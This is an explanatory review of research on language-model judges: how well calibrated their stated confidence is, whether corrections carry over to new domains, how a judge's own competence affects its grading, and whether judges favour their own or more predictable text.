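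The researchers measured the effect using the model's raw scores (logits) for the numbers it might write next, because they needed a quantity that changes smoothly. They averaged the logits for six high numbers between 70 and 99 and subtracted the average for six low numbers between 0 and 30. A larger difference means the model is more likely to state high confidence, and the difference closely followed the confidence the models then stated.

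Inserting the truth lowered this measure on some questions, raised it on others and hardly changed it on the rest. Zhao and colleagues used only the questions where it fell sharply to search for a circuit, a small set of connections that produces most of a behaviour. They found one with less than 0.6% of the network's connections, mainly in the middle and later layers. Keeping only those connections preserved at least 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's lean towards high numbers. Within each model, largely the same components appeared for all three sets of questions.

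A control experiment on Qwen2.5-3B tested whether this circuit responds to whether an answer is true. Asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, the model had answered "architect". Zhao and colleagues replaced this with the correct answer ("politician"), a rewording of it ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an unrelated phrase ("board game"), and did the same for other questions. The measure fell by 8.5 logits with the correct answer, 8.2 with the rewording, 7.7 with the plausible wrong answer and 8.7 with the unrelated phrase. Since every replacement lowered it by about the same amount, the confidence had apparently been high because the answer was the model's own.

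That result holds for the questions they selected, which were those where the truth lowered the model's confidence. This selection left out the cases where the model may have recognised the truth. Among questions where the truth raised confidence, they found a different circuit that shared none of its ten main components with the first. These models may therefore have one mechanism that supports whatever they have said and another that responds to a right answer. The experiment can't show which dominates when a model judges someone else's work, because the models only rated what appeared to be their own answers.

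Weakening the circuit reduced overconfidence. Zhao and colleagues calculated the average change in activity that came with the model's own wrong answers, then subtracted a fraction of it while the model stated its confidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, Llama-3.2-3B's calibration error fell from 57 points to 2. This supports the claim that the circuit causes much of the overconfidence.

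Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a two-parameter curve to labelled examples, takes fewer resources than editing and gave a lower calibration error in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues published. Stronger editing also seems to have erased useful differences between answers. They tracked the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which penalises poor discrimination as well as poor calibration. For Llama on PopQA, the edit that cut the calibration error to 2 points had a Brier score of 0.161, while a milder edit with an error of 6 points had a better score of 0.146.

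### Newer models and better prompts

Much of this evidence comes from small open models that gave a confidence score with no reasoning. Hsiao tested ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,700 examples of judging whether a text was faithful to its source. With a plain rubric, their calibration errors ranged from 8 to 18 points, well below most of the errors measured on JudgeBench.

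He then added a warning to the prompt that the judge had been consistently overconfident in past evaluations, and an instruction to argue for "True" and for "False" before deciding. Calibration improved for all ten models. The error fell from 9.1 points to 3.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 12.7 to 9.1 for GPT-5.4, and from 13.1 to 11.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Nearly all of that improvement came from the warning, which cut the error by about 4 points on its own, while the debate alone changed it by 0.2 points or less. This helps anyone who needs a usable number from a judge, but it also means that a sentence with no information about the answer can change a judge's stated confidence about as much as Kim and Kang did by replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

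The longer prompt, with both additions, lowered the older models' balanced accuracy by 1.8 points and raised the newer models' by 0.7. (Hsiao calls the older group "pre-2025", but it includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in April and June 2025.) On a separate test with summaries, the stated confidence of successive GPT models agreed increasingly well with expert ratings, while the agreement of scores based on token probabilities went up and down.

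However, the newer models were not better calibrated. With the full prompt, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 4.1 points and GPT-5.4 had 9.1. The task seems to matter more than the model generation. On Hsiao's examples with the plain rubric, GPT-4o had an error of 8 points and an accuracy of about 81%. On JudgeBench, its error was 39 points and its accuracy was about 50%. The comparison is rough because the prompts and exact measures differed, but the gap in error is far larger than any Hsiao found between generations.

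Hsiao's results are good evidence for relying on a judge's stated confidence when the judge can do the task. Li and colleagues found confident errors in GPT-6's pairwise grading, which suggests that newer models still make such errors on harder material.

### Reading confidence from the activations

A judge's internal activations may give a better estimate of whether its verdict is right than the confidence it states. To test this, Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes on several open judges. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They used the activations at the last token of the judge's output, and chose the weights using about 23,000 labelled comparisons so that the total would predict whether the verdict was right.

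The probes were much better calibrated than the judges' own statements. On new examples from the correctness part of the training benchmark, the calibration error for Llama 70B fell from 13 points to 2.5. On JudgeBench, which was not in the probes' training data, it fell from 14.5 to 7.7 for Llama 70B and from 10.7 to 5.9 for Qwen 32B. A probe also needs only one run of the judge, whereas repeated sampling needed ten.

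The probes were hardly better than the stated confidence at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the AUROC with Llama 70B was 0.58 for both measures. With Qwen 32B it was 0.69 for the stated confidence and 0.71 for the probe, and with GPT-OSS-20B it was 0.64 and 0.62. If the judges' activations held more accurate information about which verdicts were wrong, this kind of probe didn't find it. The probes mainly lowered the level of confidence to match the judges' accuracy. A more complicated probe might find more. The two measures also weren't fully independent, because the judges had already written out their uncertainty before the probe read the activations.

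Lowering a judge's confidence improves calibration only where the confidence was too high. On RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, most of the probes made calibration worse. For Llama 8B, calibration error rose from 4 points with stated confidence to 14.5 with the probe. A correction learned on one mix of questions was therefore wrong for another. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and argue that this suits uses where a false positive is especially harmful.

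### Whether a correction carries over to a new subject

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had 13 judges score answers in eight domains, including school maths, code, reading comprehension and summaries. They fitted a correction on labelled answers from one domain and applied it to another, for 1,176 combinations of judges, domains and answer-writing models.

They compared several corrections, of which two were the simplest. Temperature scaling converts the score to log-odds and divides by a number T:

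corrected log-odds = log-odds / T.

With T = 2, a score of 90% becomes 75% and a score of 10% becomes 25%, so every score moves towards 50%. Platt scaling uses two numbers, a and b:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b.

The extra term b can move all the scores up or down together, so the curve can reflect how often answers are right in the domain where it was fitted. In a fifth of the fits, a was close to zero, so the correction gave nearly every answer the same score. That score will be wrong in a domain where answers are right more or less often.

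For the eight main judges (1.1 to 7 billion parameters), Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened the Brier score in 34% of transfers, and temperature scaling did so in 13%. When Afrin and Shihab instead fitted the temperature on 16 labelled answers from the new domain, the score worsened in 9%.

Even after the best of these corrections, the judges' scores carried little useful information. Correction with the 16 labels lowered their average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering 50% every time. Much of the improvement may have come from pulling extreme scores towards the middle.

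Corrections fitted on another domain were riskier for better judges. Among four newer judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened results in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best raw scores, with an average Brier score of 0.232 (lower is better), and Platt scaling from another domain raised it to about 0.284. Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain lowered it to about 0.18.

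These numbers come from only 40 answers per domain, all written by models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Afrin and Shihab say the judge was also given a reference answer, so the study doesn't test judging without one.

The difference in how often answers were right in the two domains was a poor guide to whether a transfer would go badly. The size of that difference had a correlation of 0.25 with the harm from Platt scaling, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

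Afrin and Shihab also give a small example of why it can't be relied on. Suppose a judge scores half the answers at 25% and half at 75%, and half of all answers are right. In one domain the scores are accurate. In another, the answers scored at 25% are right 75% of the time and the answers scored at 75% are right 25% of the time. Both domains have the same scores and overall accuracy, but the calibration error is 0 in the first and 50 points in the second. No method can tell the two apart without some labels from the new domain.

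Changing the prompt can also make a correction less accurate, even when the questions and answers stay the same. Besides stated confidence, Kim and Kang measured the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to the tokens of its own answer, which is the inverse of perplexity. This measure averaged 0.15 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. For every model and dataset they tested, a correction fitted under one prompt and applied under the other gave a worse Brier score than one fitted under the prompt where it was applied.

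Even if a correction carries over, it doesn't change the order of the answers as long as higher scores stay higher, so a wrong answer that outscored the right one still will. Better calibration also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, the judge accepted any answer scored at 50% or more and received a fixed penalty for declining to decide. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains pushed many scores below 50%, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

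## How grading depends on the judge's ability to answer the question

A judge that can answer 70% of the questions on a test may still be unable to answer the one it is grading, so its competence has to be defined separately for each question. This matters in practice because an evaluation can become biased or unstable when the judge's performance is uneven across the test set (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026).

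The main studies comparing judges' grading with their own answers recorded only verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", not the judges' confidence. Their results show on which questions a verdict is informative about the answer, but not how sure the judge was. A judge whose verdicts are little better than guesses could report 55% or 95% confidence.

### Agreement with experts

For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered each question once. Three annotators graded each of the 1,200 answers, marking an answer wrong if any part was wrong, and the researchers discarded the 14% on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then graded the remaining answers. Since these judges had also answered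 the questions, the researchers could split each judge's verdicts by whether its own answer to the question was right.

They measured agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement a judge would reach by giving the same number of "correct" verdicts at random. If 80% of the answers are right, a judge that approves everything agrees with the annotators 80% of the time but has a κ of 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. In *Reliability without Validity*, a comparison of 21 judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out that the uncorrected agreement rate overstates how well a judge can tell answers apart.

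The April 2026 revision of *No Free Labels* gives these values of κ for grading one answer at a time:

| Judge | No reference, judge had answered correctly | No reference, judge had answered wrongly | Human reference, judge had answered correctly | Human reference, judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
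| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges agreed with the annotators much less on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. GPT-4o's agreement score on those questions was 0.16, with a margin of error of 0.14, so its verdicts on them may have been barely better than chance.

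Yi 1.5 34B shows almost no drop, mainly because it graded badly even on questions it had answered correctly. Its result also depends on the prompt. With reworded instructions, its κ was 0.25 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.05 on those it had not. A judge that can answer a question can evidently still grade answers to it badly, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that judges often pick the worse answer to problems they can solve.

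Yi's κ over all the questions was 0.38, higher than in either group. This can happen when a judge approves answers more often on questions it solved, and those answers are also more often right. The overall κ then partly reflects how well the judge tells easy questions from hard ones. Pooling the questions raised Claude Sonnet's AUROC in a similar way in Chen and colleagues' study.

### Whether the judge or the question is responsible

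The questions a judge gets wrong tend to be hard, and hard questions may be difficult to grade for reasons unrelated to what the judge knows. For instance, their answers may be longer or contain subtler mistakes.

The comparison also has a statistical problem, because κ depends on the share of right answers as well as on the judge. Krumdick and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of approved answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge approves. Together, κ and F1 imply that about two thirds of the answers were right on the questions GPT-4o had solved, and about a sixth on the others. A judge that approves 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whether or not it can solve the question, would have a κ of 0.46 on the solved questions and 0.26 on the others. Much of GPT-4o's drop from 0.46 to 0.16 could therefore have occurred without any change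 in how well it graded.

Pairwise grading avoids this problem, because every pair in the study contained one right answer and one wrong one. GPT-4o's κ still fell from 0.78 on questions it had solved to 0.30 on the others, and Phi 4's fell from 0.67 to −0.08, so the statistic alone doesn't explain the drop. However, the pairs included the judge's own answers, which were right on the questions it had solved and wrong on the others, so a judge that merely favoured its own answers would also do well on the first group and badly on the second.

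The judges' improvement when given a reference is better evidence that they lacked knowledge, because it compares verdicts on the same answers with and without a reference. On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, seeing an expert's answer raised its κ from 0.16 to 0.81. A reference would have helped much less if the answers had been hard to grade because they were long or badly written. With references, even Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the annotators more than GPT-4o did without them (0.63 vs. 0.47 over all questions).

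Krumdick and colleagues also tried other kinds of reference, using only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. These are the results for all five judges together:

| Reference | κ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.46 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified by experts | 0.61 |
| Human-written | 0.69 |

A reference helps mostly by being correct, whoever wrote it. An irrelevant reference made little difference, so just having something to compare the answer with isn't enough. References can't be assumed to be correct, though. GPT-4 wrote the original references for the 40 maths and reasoning questions, and 15 of those references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

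This part of the study partly controls for difficulty, since GPT-4o had solved every question in it. Without a reference, judges still had a κ of only 0.22 on questions they had failed, compared with 0.56 on questions they had solved. Giving them GPT-4o's verified answer as a reference raised the 0.22 to 0.52. Some of the questions were no doubt harder than others, though, and the share of right answers probably differed between the two groups.

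A correct reference answer would also help a judge grade a question that no model could solve, so the improvement in grading doesn't show that the judge's own failure to solve the question matters apart from the question's difficulty. A cleaner test would give the same answers to judges that can solve the question and judges that can't, and compare their grading after adjusting for how well each judge grades in general.

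The references also gave the judges the annotators' answer key. The annotators had instructions to grade against the reference and treat it as correct, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the annotators' conventions rather than gaining knowledge. For example, the answer to one question is a loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of a loan divided by the value of the assets behind it. The reference answer is 34.5%, calculated by first subtracting about $20 million, the stake that the lender has to keep, from the asset value. Dividing by the full value gives 33.3%. A judge that knew a lot about finance could disagree with the annotators here until it saw the reference.

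### How difficulty and the writer change the verdict

Zhou and colleagues found that their judges rejected more right answers on harder problems. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all their models, so this measure hardly depended on the individual judge's ability.

Zhou and colleagues say that judges often reject right answers because they compare them with wrong solutions of their own. They used another model to search the judges' written reasoning for such mistakes, and found them in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. This is fairly direct evidence that a judge's inability to solve a problem affects its verdicts. The other 61% must have had some other cause, unless the search missed mistakes.

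Whether a judge caught a wrong answer depended more on which model had written it than on the problem's difficulty. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the judge's competence was about the same for both writers. Weaker models' solutions more often contained contradictions and other errors that were easy to see. A stronger model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there.

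Knowing that a judge solves a problem half the time isn't enough to tell how reliable its approval is, because the same judge on the same problems can catch one model's mistakes fairly well and be almost useless for catching another's. A false-positive rate measured on weak models' answers will underestimate the rate on strong models' answers.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the judges within narrow bands of difficulty, another way to separate competence from difficulty. They used balanced accuracy, so the share of correct answers doesn't distort the comparison.

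- On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own solve rate, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard problems, with success rates of 10% to 30%, better solvers were hardly better judges. Balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65%, and in the other subjects it didn't improve at all.
- On easy problems, with success rates of 80% to 90%, judging improved rapidly once a judge's solve rate passed about 90%.

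The result for medium problems is good evidence that the judge's competence matters beyond the difficulty of the problem. But this is a comparison between models, and a model that solves more problems is probably also better at following an argument and spotting a contradiction, so the comparison can't show that solving a particular problem is what helps a judge grade answers to it.

The judges in *No Free Labels* were all released in 2024, and current models can answer many more of its questions. Judges should therefore lack the answer less often, but developers also give them harder material as models improve. Zhou and colleagues found that the main trends for difficulty and for the writer also held for models trained to reason at length and for Qwen3-235B. However, longer reasoning helped the judges and changed how difficulty affected their rejection of wrong answers.

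*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test of language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When a language model graded the exam, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners' marks. Both results are consistent with the idea that grading depends on the judge's ability to answer the question, but they don't show that the marks were worst on the questions the judge couldn't answer.

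### How closely answering and judging go together

Zhou and colleagues found, as several earlier studies had, that models with higher solve rates are better judges on average. This doesn't mean that a given model judges well on exactly the questions it can solve. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Before You Judge*, using 11 judges and 21 sets of questions. The judges worked step by step and graded answers from three generally weaker models without a reference answer.

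A judge's F1 depends partly on how many of the answers it grades are right. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 89% on the questions it had answered correctly and 33% on the others. The gap suggests a large effect of competence, but a judge with no ability could produce the same scores by approving every answer, if 80% of the answers were right in the first group and 20% in the second.

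Lin and colleagues therefore also split the answers by whether they were right, which gives the four cells described earlier. The judges did better on right answers than on wrong ones, whether or not they had solved the question, because they were lenient. On average, the share of answers each judge marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Lin and colleagues call this excess of "correct" verdicts overconfidence, but it does not measure the judges' stated confidence. In the toy model, the excess corresponds to a fallback score that is too high.

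The judges were too lenient even on questions they had solved. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 rejected only about 60% of wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they had answered correctly themselves. Some of their correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each judge answered only once. Still, a judge that applied its own knowledge should have rejected nearly all of the wrong answers.

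To get a single figure for the link between answering and judging, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation, which removes the influence of whether the candidate was right. Let G record whether the judge answered the question correctly, J whether its verdict was correct, and A whether the candidate was right. Then

r(G,J given A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)].

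Lin and colleagues published 33 of these correlations, for 11 judges on three datasets. Twenty-five were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. On MMLU-Pro they ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. The researchers conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

A weak correlation between whether a judge can solve a question and whether it grades answers to it correctly can still reflect a large difference in accuracy. Suppose a judge solves half the questions, and its verdicts are correct 84% of the time on those and 56% of the time on the rest. Most people would call that a large difference, but the correlation is only about 0.3. Leniency lowers the correlation further, because a judge that approves nearly every right answer can benefit from its knowledge only when the answer is wrong. Using a single attempt at each question to measure whether the judge can solve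 it also weakens the correlation. The correlations do rule out a judge that grades well whenever it can answer and badly whenever it can't.

Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as the reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. Some increase was inevitable, because a judge that compares candidates with its own answer will tend to be right when that answer is right. But such a large increase suggests that the judges had not consistently relied on answers of their own before, even when they reasoned step by step.

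The judges' F1 on MMLU-Pro improved when they used their own answers, but only if they could answer more than about half the questions correctly. Krumdick and colleagues found a similar trade-off when GPT-4o graded pairs of responses. Giving it its own answer as a reference raised κ from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered κ from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others.

### When the judge's answers become the answer key

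Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the extreme case, in which the judge's own answers are the only standard. They took models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions, used one model's answers as the key, and calculated how accurate the other models appeared, without prompting any model to grade.

The result depends on how often models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

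A judge that serves as the answer key makes two kinds of error. It gives credit for mistakes it shares with the candidate, and it denies credit for right answers to questions it got wrong itself. If q is the rate at which their wrong answers match, then

apparent accuracy − true accuracy = q × (share both got wrong) − (share only the candidate got right).

For example, suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and q is 60%:

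| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 90 |
| Right answers that match the judge's | 55 | 78 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 9 | 5 |
| Apparent accuracy | 64% | 83% |

The judge overrates the weaker model by 4 points and underrates the stronger one by 7, so a true difference of 30 points shrinks to 19. Kim and colleagues found that each judge they plotted overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. A score from such a judge measures agreement with the judge and can't show that another model knows more than the judge does.

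Judges that read and grade an answer don't seem to rely only on their own answers when grading strong models. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, judges accepted nearly all of the strongest models' right answers on problems that every model had solved at least once, but they also accepted many of those models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's errors. If a judge accepted that share of a strong model's wrong answers and 95% of its right ones, it would estimate the model's accuracy at about 93% when the true figure was 80%. A judge that relied only on its own answers would tend to underrate such a model, so something in the strong models' answers must be leading judges to accept them.

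## Whether judges favour text they find easy to predict

Judge models may approve strong models' wrong answers because they give higher scores to text they can predict more easily, regardless of its content. Several studies have found that judges prefer predictable text, but it is much less clear that predictability causes the preference, and hardly any of the studies measured the judges' confidence.

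### Measuring predictability

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a particular model. At each point in the text, the model has assigned some probability to the token that comes next. If those probabilities are p1 to pN, then

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N).

If a model assigns the four tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. If each token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Some researchers report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is the average surprise per token. It is 1.04 for a perplexity of 2.8 and 2.30 for a perplexity of 10.

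Each token's probability depends on the text before it, so the result can change a lot with the prompt. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) at first scored short stories without the writing prompt. The one-word story "Silence" had an average surprise of 6.2 (a perplexity of nearly 500), largely because no earlier text indicated what the story would be about. They then included the prompt and averaged the surprise over the story's tokens only.

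A text can be familiar in this sense without being fluent. In an example from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive passage had one of the lowest perplexities, while a short, well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest.

Familiar text can also be false. A model that has often read that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will predict that claim easily. Models usually predict their own writing more easily than other writing, but a stock phrase from another model or a person can be just as predictable.

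### The comparison with human votes

The best-known evidence that judges favour familiar text comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025, first released in 2024). They investigated why some judges favour their own answers even when they aren't told who wrote each one. They used data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one.

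They calculated the difference in the judge's perplexity between the two replies in each pair and sorted the pairs into bins by that difference. They then compared how often the judge and the human voters picked reply A in each bin. If predictability influenced the judge only as much as it influences people, the two rates would rise and fall together.

Five of the six models clearly favoured replies with lower perplexity, and four of them did so more strongly than the human voters. In a further test, Llama models up to Llama 3.1 also responded to perplexity more than people did.

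Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own reply from those that didn't. At a given perplexity difference, four of the six models picked a reply about equally often whether or not they had written it. They concluded that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text, since a model's own replies tend to have lower perplexity. They couldn't test this on GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight models they measured, because its perplexities weren't available.

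The human votes are a useful control because they show how much of the preference for predictable replies people share. But people may miss a factual error that the judge detects, so a difference between their votes and the judge's isn't always the judge's mistake. Human votes may also be noisier. If people voted at random 30% of the time, a true 70% preference for the more predictable replies would appear as 64%, and a judge with the same preference but less noisy votes would look biased.

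The larger problem is that nobody experimentally changed the perplexity of the replies. Replies with low perplexity may also have been longer, better organised or more often correct, and the judge could have been responding to any of these qualities instead.

### How much of self-preference it explains

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examined whether judges prefer answers from their own model family. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared the families' answers to 194 open-ended prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. On average, an answer got 55.1% support from the judge of its own family and 48.3% from the other judges.

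Answers from the judge's own model family were much more predictable to it, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other answers. After controls for quality, length and style, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35%. Adding a control for predictability lowered that figure to about 12%, a 61% reduction on the log-odds scale.

This does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Awuni and colleagues point out that something else could make an answer both more predictable and more highly rated, and that adding a variable to this kind of model can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. They also measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer. Still, the result suggests that familiarity, or something closely tied to it, contributes to family preference, and that some of the preference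 has another source.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the explanation more directly by comparing answers of similar perplexity. Their judges gave yes/no verdicts on single criteria, such as whether a program passes a particular test. The researchers measured how often a judge passed an answer on a criterion it had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

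For nine open models, they sorted all the answers into quarters by the judge's perplexity. If familiarity explained self-preference, the ratio within each quarter should be close to 1. These are the results for the quarter with the lowest perplexity:

| Benchmark | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
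| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

Judges' own answers rarely fell in the other quarters, so the ratios there are too uncertain to use. On programming, self-preference persisted among familiar answers. There was no excess on instructions and only a tiny one on medical conversations, where a majority vote of five judge models set the standard of correctness.

A quarter of all answers is also a wide group, so the judge's own answers could still have been the most predictable ones in it. If they were, the comparison didn't fully remove the effect of familiarity. The ratios also can't show whether judges favour predictable text in general. A judge that passed familiar wrong answers too easily, no matter who wrote them, would still have a ratio of 1.

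Pombal and colleagues ran similar checks on length and self-recognition. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own answers and 5.32 for the longest quarter, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. It rose much less on HealthBench, from 0.96 to 1.10, and showed no clear trend on IFEval.

For self-recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written an answer. On LiveCodeBench the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own answers that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. That looks like strong support for recognition as the cause, but a judge might recognise its own writing precisely because it finds it predictable. (Some measured self-preference may also be ordinary error: according to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), it shrinks sharply once researchers control for judges' mistakes.)

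### Preference across languages

If judges simply favoured predictable text, they should treat answers in different languages alike when the answers have equal perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages. The judge chose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language.

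A dataset's answer can have high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently. To reduce this effect, the researchers had each judge answer the question, then used GPT-4.1 to fit the dataset's right and wrong answers into the judge's own phrasing. They calculated perplexity only over the words that carried the answer.

The correlation between the difference in log perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

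Perplexity and language together predicted the judge's preference better than perplexity alone. The improvement was largest for low-resource languages such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese. So perplexity doesn't fully explain a judge's bias against Yoruba answers.

This result probably somewhat understates the role of familiarity. Zhou, Luo and colleagues couldn't check all of GPT-4.1's rewritten answers. Errors in measuring perplexity would also make it look less important and language more important. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages. A model may split a Yoruba word into many pieces, and once it has seen the first few, the rest may be easy to predict.

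### From correlation to cause

The argument that familiarity causes the preference has three premises:

1. A judge finds some texts easier to predict than others of the same quality.
2. It prefers the predictable texts more than their quality justifies.
3. The predictability produces that preference, rather than something that goes with it.

Texts of the same quality almost certainly differ in predictability, because rewording a sentence can change its perplexity a great deal without making it better or worse.

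The evidence that judges favour predictable text too much is mixed. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of their models favoured it more than human voters did. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign of an excessive preference in seven small judges comparing short stories. When asked which story was better, only one judge detectably favoured the more predictable story, by about 2 points on an average pair. Further training made the judges' own writing more predictable but hardly changed their preference for predictable stories. However, the study used only ten writing prompts, and the two stories in a pair always came from different stages of training, so a judge could have been responding to some other difference between the stages.

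The claim that predictability itself causes the preference has the weakest support, because a correct answer may be more predictable to a judge that has learned it. Suppose a judge is given "The capital of Australia is" and assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" a probability of 0.05. The perplexities of these one-word answers are about 1.1 and 20. If the judge prefers "Canberra", it is favouring the more predictable answer, but it is also using what it has learned. Correcting for perplexity would discard that knowledge.

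Answer quality could also explain why judges seem to favour predictable text. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that when stronger models preferred their own answers, those answers were often better. If a model both writes good answers and finds them predictable, its preference for quality will look like a preference for familiar text.

This could also explain part of the correlation in *Fairness or Fluency?*. On questions the judge can answer, it will tend to find the right option more predictable and prefer it, while on other questions it may do neither. Mixing the two kinds of question produces a correlation between perplexity and preference even if familiar wording has no effect.

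The explanation is much less convincing for questions the judge can't answer. The most predictable answer to such a question may be a common mistake, and in the toy model, a judge that scores it higher because it is familiar could rank it above a right answer. A good test would therefore use questions the judge gets wrong and compare two answers that are both right or both wrong. Conversation data like Chatbot Arena's can't supply such pairs, because most of the prompts have no answer key.

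### Rewording the answer

A researcher could separate familiarity from correctness by writing two versions of the same right answer, one more predictable than the other, and doing the same for a wrong answer. The judge's own perplexity on each version would show whether the rewording had worked. If the more predictable version scored higher in both cases, knowledge of the right answer couldn't be the reason. The versions would need to match in length and tone, and people would need to confirm that they were equally clear, since a judge may respond to those qualities too.

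*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes a paraphrase test of this kind, on the principle that a robust judge should give a paraphrase the same score as the original. Failing the test shows that a judge is sensitive to wording, but not that familiarity is the cause, because paraphrasing also changes other things.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had judge models compare their own answer to a question about a long text with another answer. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. When they replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, four judges with published figures chose the right answer in 3 to 7 percentage points more of these cases. Kimi-K2, for example, went from 28.8% to 32.2%.

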